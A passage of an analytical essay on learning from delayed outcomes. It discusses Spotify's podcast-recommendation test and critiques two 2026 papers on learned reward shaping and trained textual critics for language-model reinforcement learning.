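Almost all of the advantage came from what the system had learned from the older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that knowledge with an uninformative starting point, the system did about as badly as the algorithm that waited. So the method still needed complete 60-day outcomes, but it got them from the older shows.

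Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users. The existing system gave every new show the same default value for long-term appeal until complete results came in, while the new one used the daily estimates. The new one did substantially better, and Spotify adopted it for podcast recommendations. The live version ranked shows by their estimated value and did not deliberately explore, so the test is stronger evidence for the predictions than for the Thompson sampling.

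This is the strongest evidence here that a system can make good decisions about a delayed outcome before observing it. Past listening habits were a good guide because new podcasts resemble old ones. There is no such history for a learned reward that gets an agent to behave in a new way. The system also chose among a few hundred shows, while a reward network may have thousands of parameters. Listening over 60 days is itself a proxy for whether people are glad they listened.

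### What language-model studies count as feedback

Language models seem a natural place to test Silver and Sutton's proposal, since developers already train them on human preferences. Yu and colleagues list detailed human feedback and preference data among the expensive signals that limit this training. Two papers from 2026 present methods for learning an extra training signal for language models and describe the problem as bilevel.

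Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned term $\Phi$ to an ordinary reward model:

$$\hat R(x,y)=R_{base}(x,y)+0.3\,\Phi(x,y),$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. Training adjusts $\Phi$ on 64 kinds of task so that the total is higher for the preferred answer $y^+$ than for the rejected answer $y^-$. The main part of the loss is

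$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat R(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat R(x,y^+)}+e^{\hat R(x,y^-)}} .$$

The learned term $\Phi$ then stays fixed while the language model trains on the combined reward. No gradient passes through the model's updates, and the method finalizes $\Phi$ without first testing whether training on the combined reward produces a better model. Despite the bilevel description, this is closer to fitting a second reward model than to meta-gradient learning.

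The learned term raised the win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 84.3% to 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers. It also raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%.

Chu attributes part of the benefit to potential-based shaping, which is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged. But without discounting, that holds only if every finished answer has the same potential $\Phi$. All answers to a prompt then get the same bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. The gains with GRPO must therefore come from changing how the reward ranks answers, so the guarantee of an unchanged best policy doesn't protect against a badly learned $\Phi$.

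The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by language models rather than people. Chu doesn't report how many pairs the learned term trained on. All the pairs existed before training began, so none of the feedback was delayed.

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) learns written advice instead of a numerical reward. One language model, the actor, attempts a problem. A second, the critic, comments on the attempt, and the actor tries again. Both models learn from the reward, which is 1 if the second answer is right.

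In one experiment, a small model was trained on 200 programming problems with plain GRPO, and 83% of its answers earned no reward. In 74% of the groups of four answers, all four got the same reward, so the group gave no signal. The model barely improved for about 600 steps, whereas with a trained critic it reached high accuracy in about 400.

In the bilevel version, the critic should give advice that works well after the actor has learned to use it. Its update is

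$$(1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is the advice, $\phi$ the critic's parameters, $R$ the reward for the second answer and $\lambda$ a fixed weight. The two averages use the current actor and an actor fully trained on the critic's advice. Fully training an actor for every update would be too expensive, so the system uses a recent saved copy of the actor instead. It never differentiates through the actor's updates.

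On 500 mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% with fixed, general advice, 41.8% with a trained critic but no bilevel term, and 46.6% with the full method. Training the critic for its effect on the actor therefore seems to matter, although using a saved copy makes it less clear why. Both averages are multiplied by $R$, so the critic learns nothing from a batch in which all the second answers are wrong. The method works because advice makes some second answers right, which helps with exploration.

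The labels here come from automatic checks, which ran programs against test cases and used another language model to judge whether mathematical answers matched the correct ones. Each answer was checked as soon as it was finished. The paper gives a batch size of 128 answers but reports 70 training iterations in one place and 1,600 in another, so there were roughly 9,000 or 205,000 checks. If a person spent a minute on each, they would take about 150 or 3,400 hours. If each result took 60 days to arrive, as at Spotify, and every iteration had to wait for the one before, even 70 iterations would take more than eleven years.
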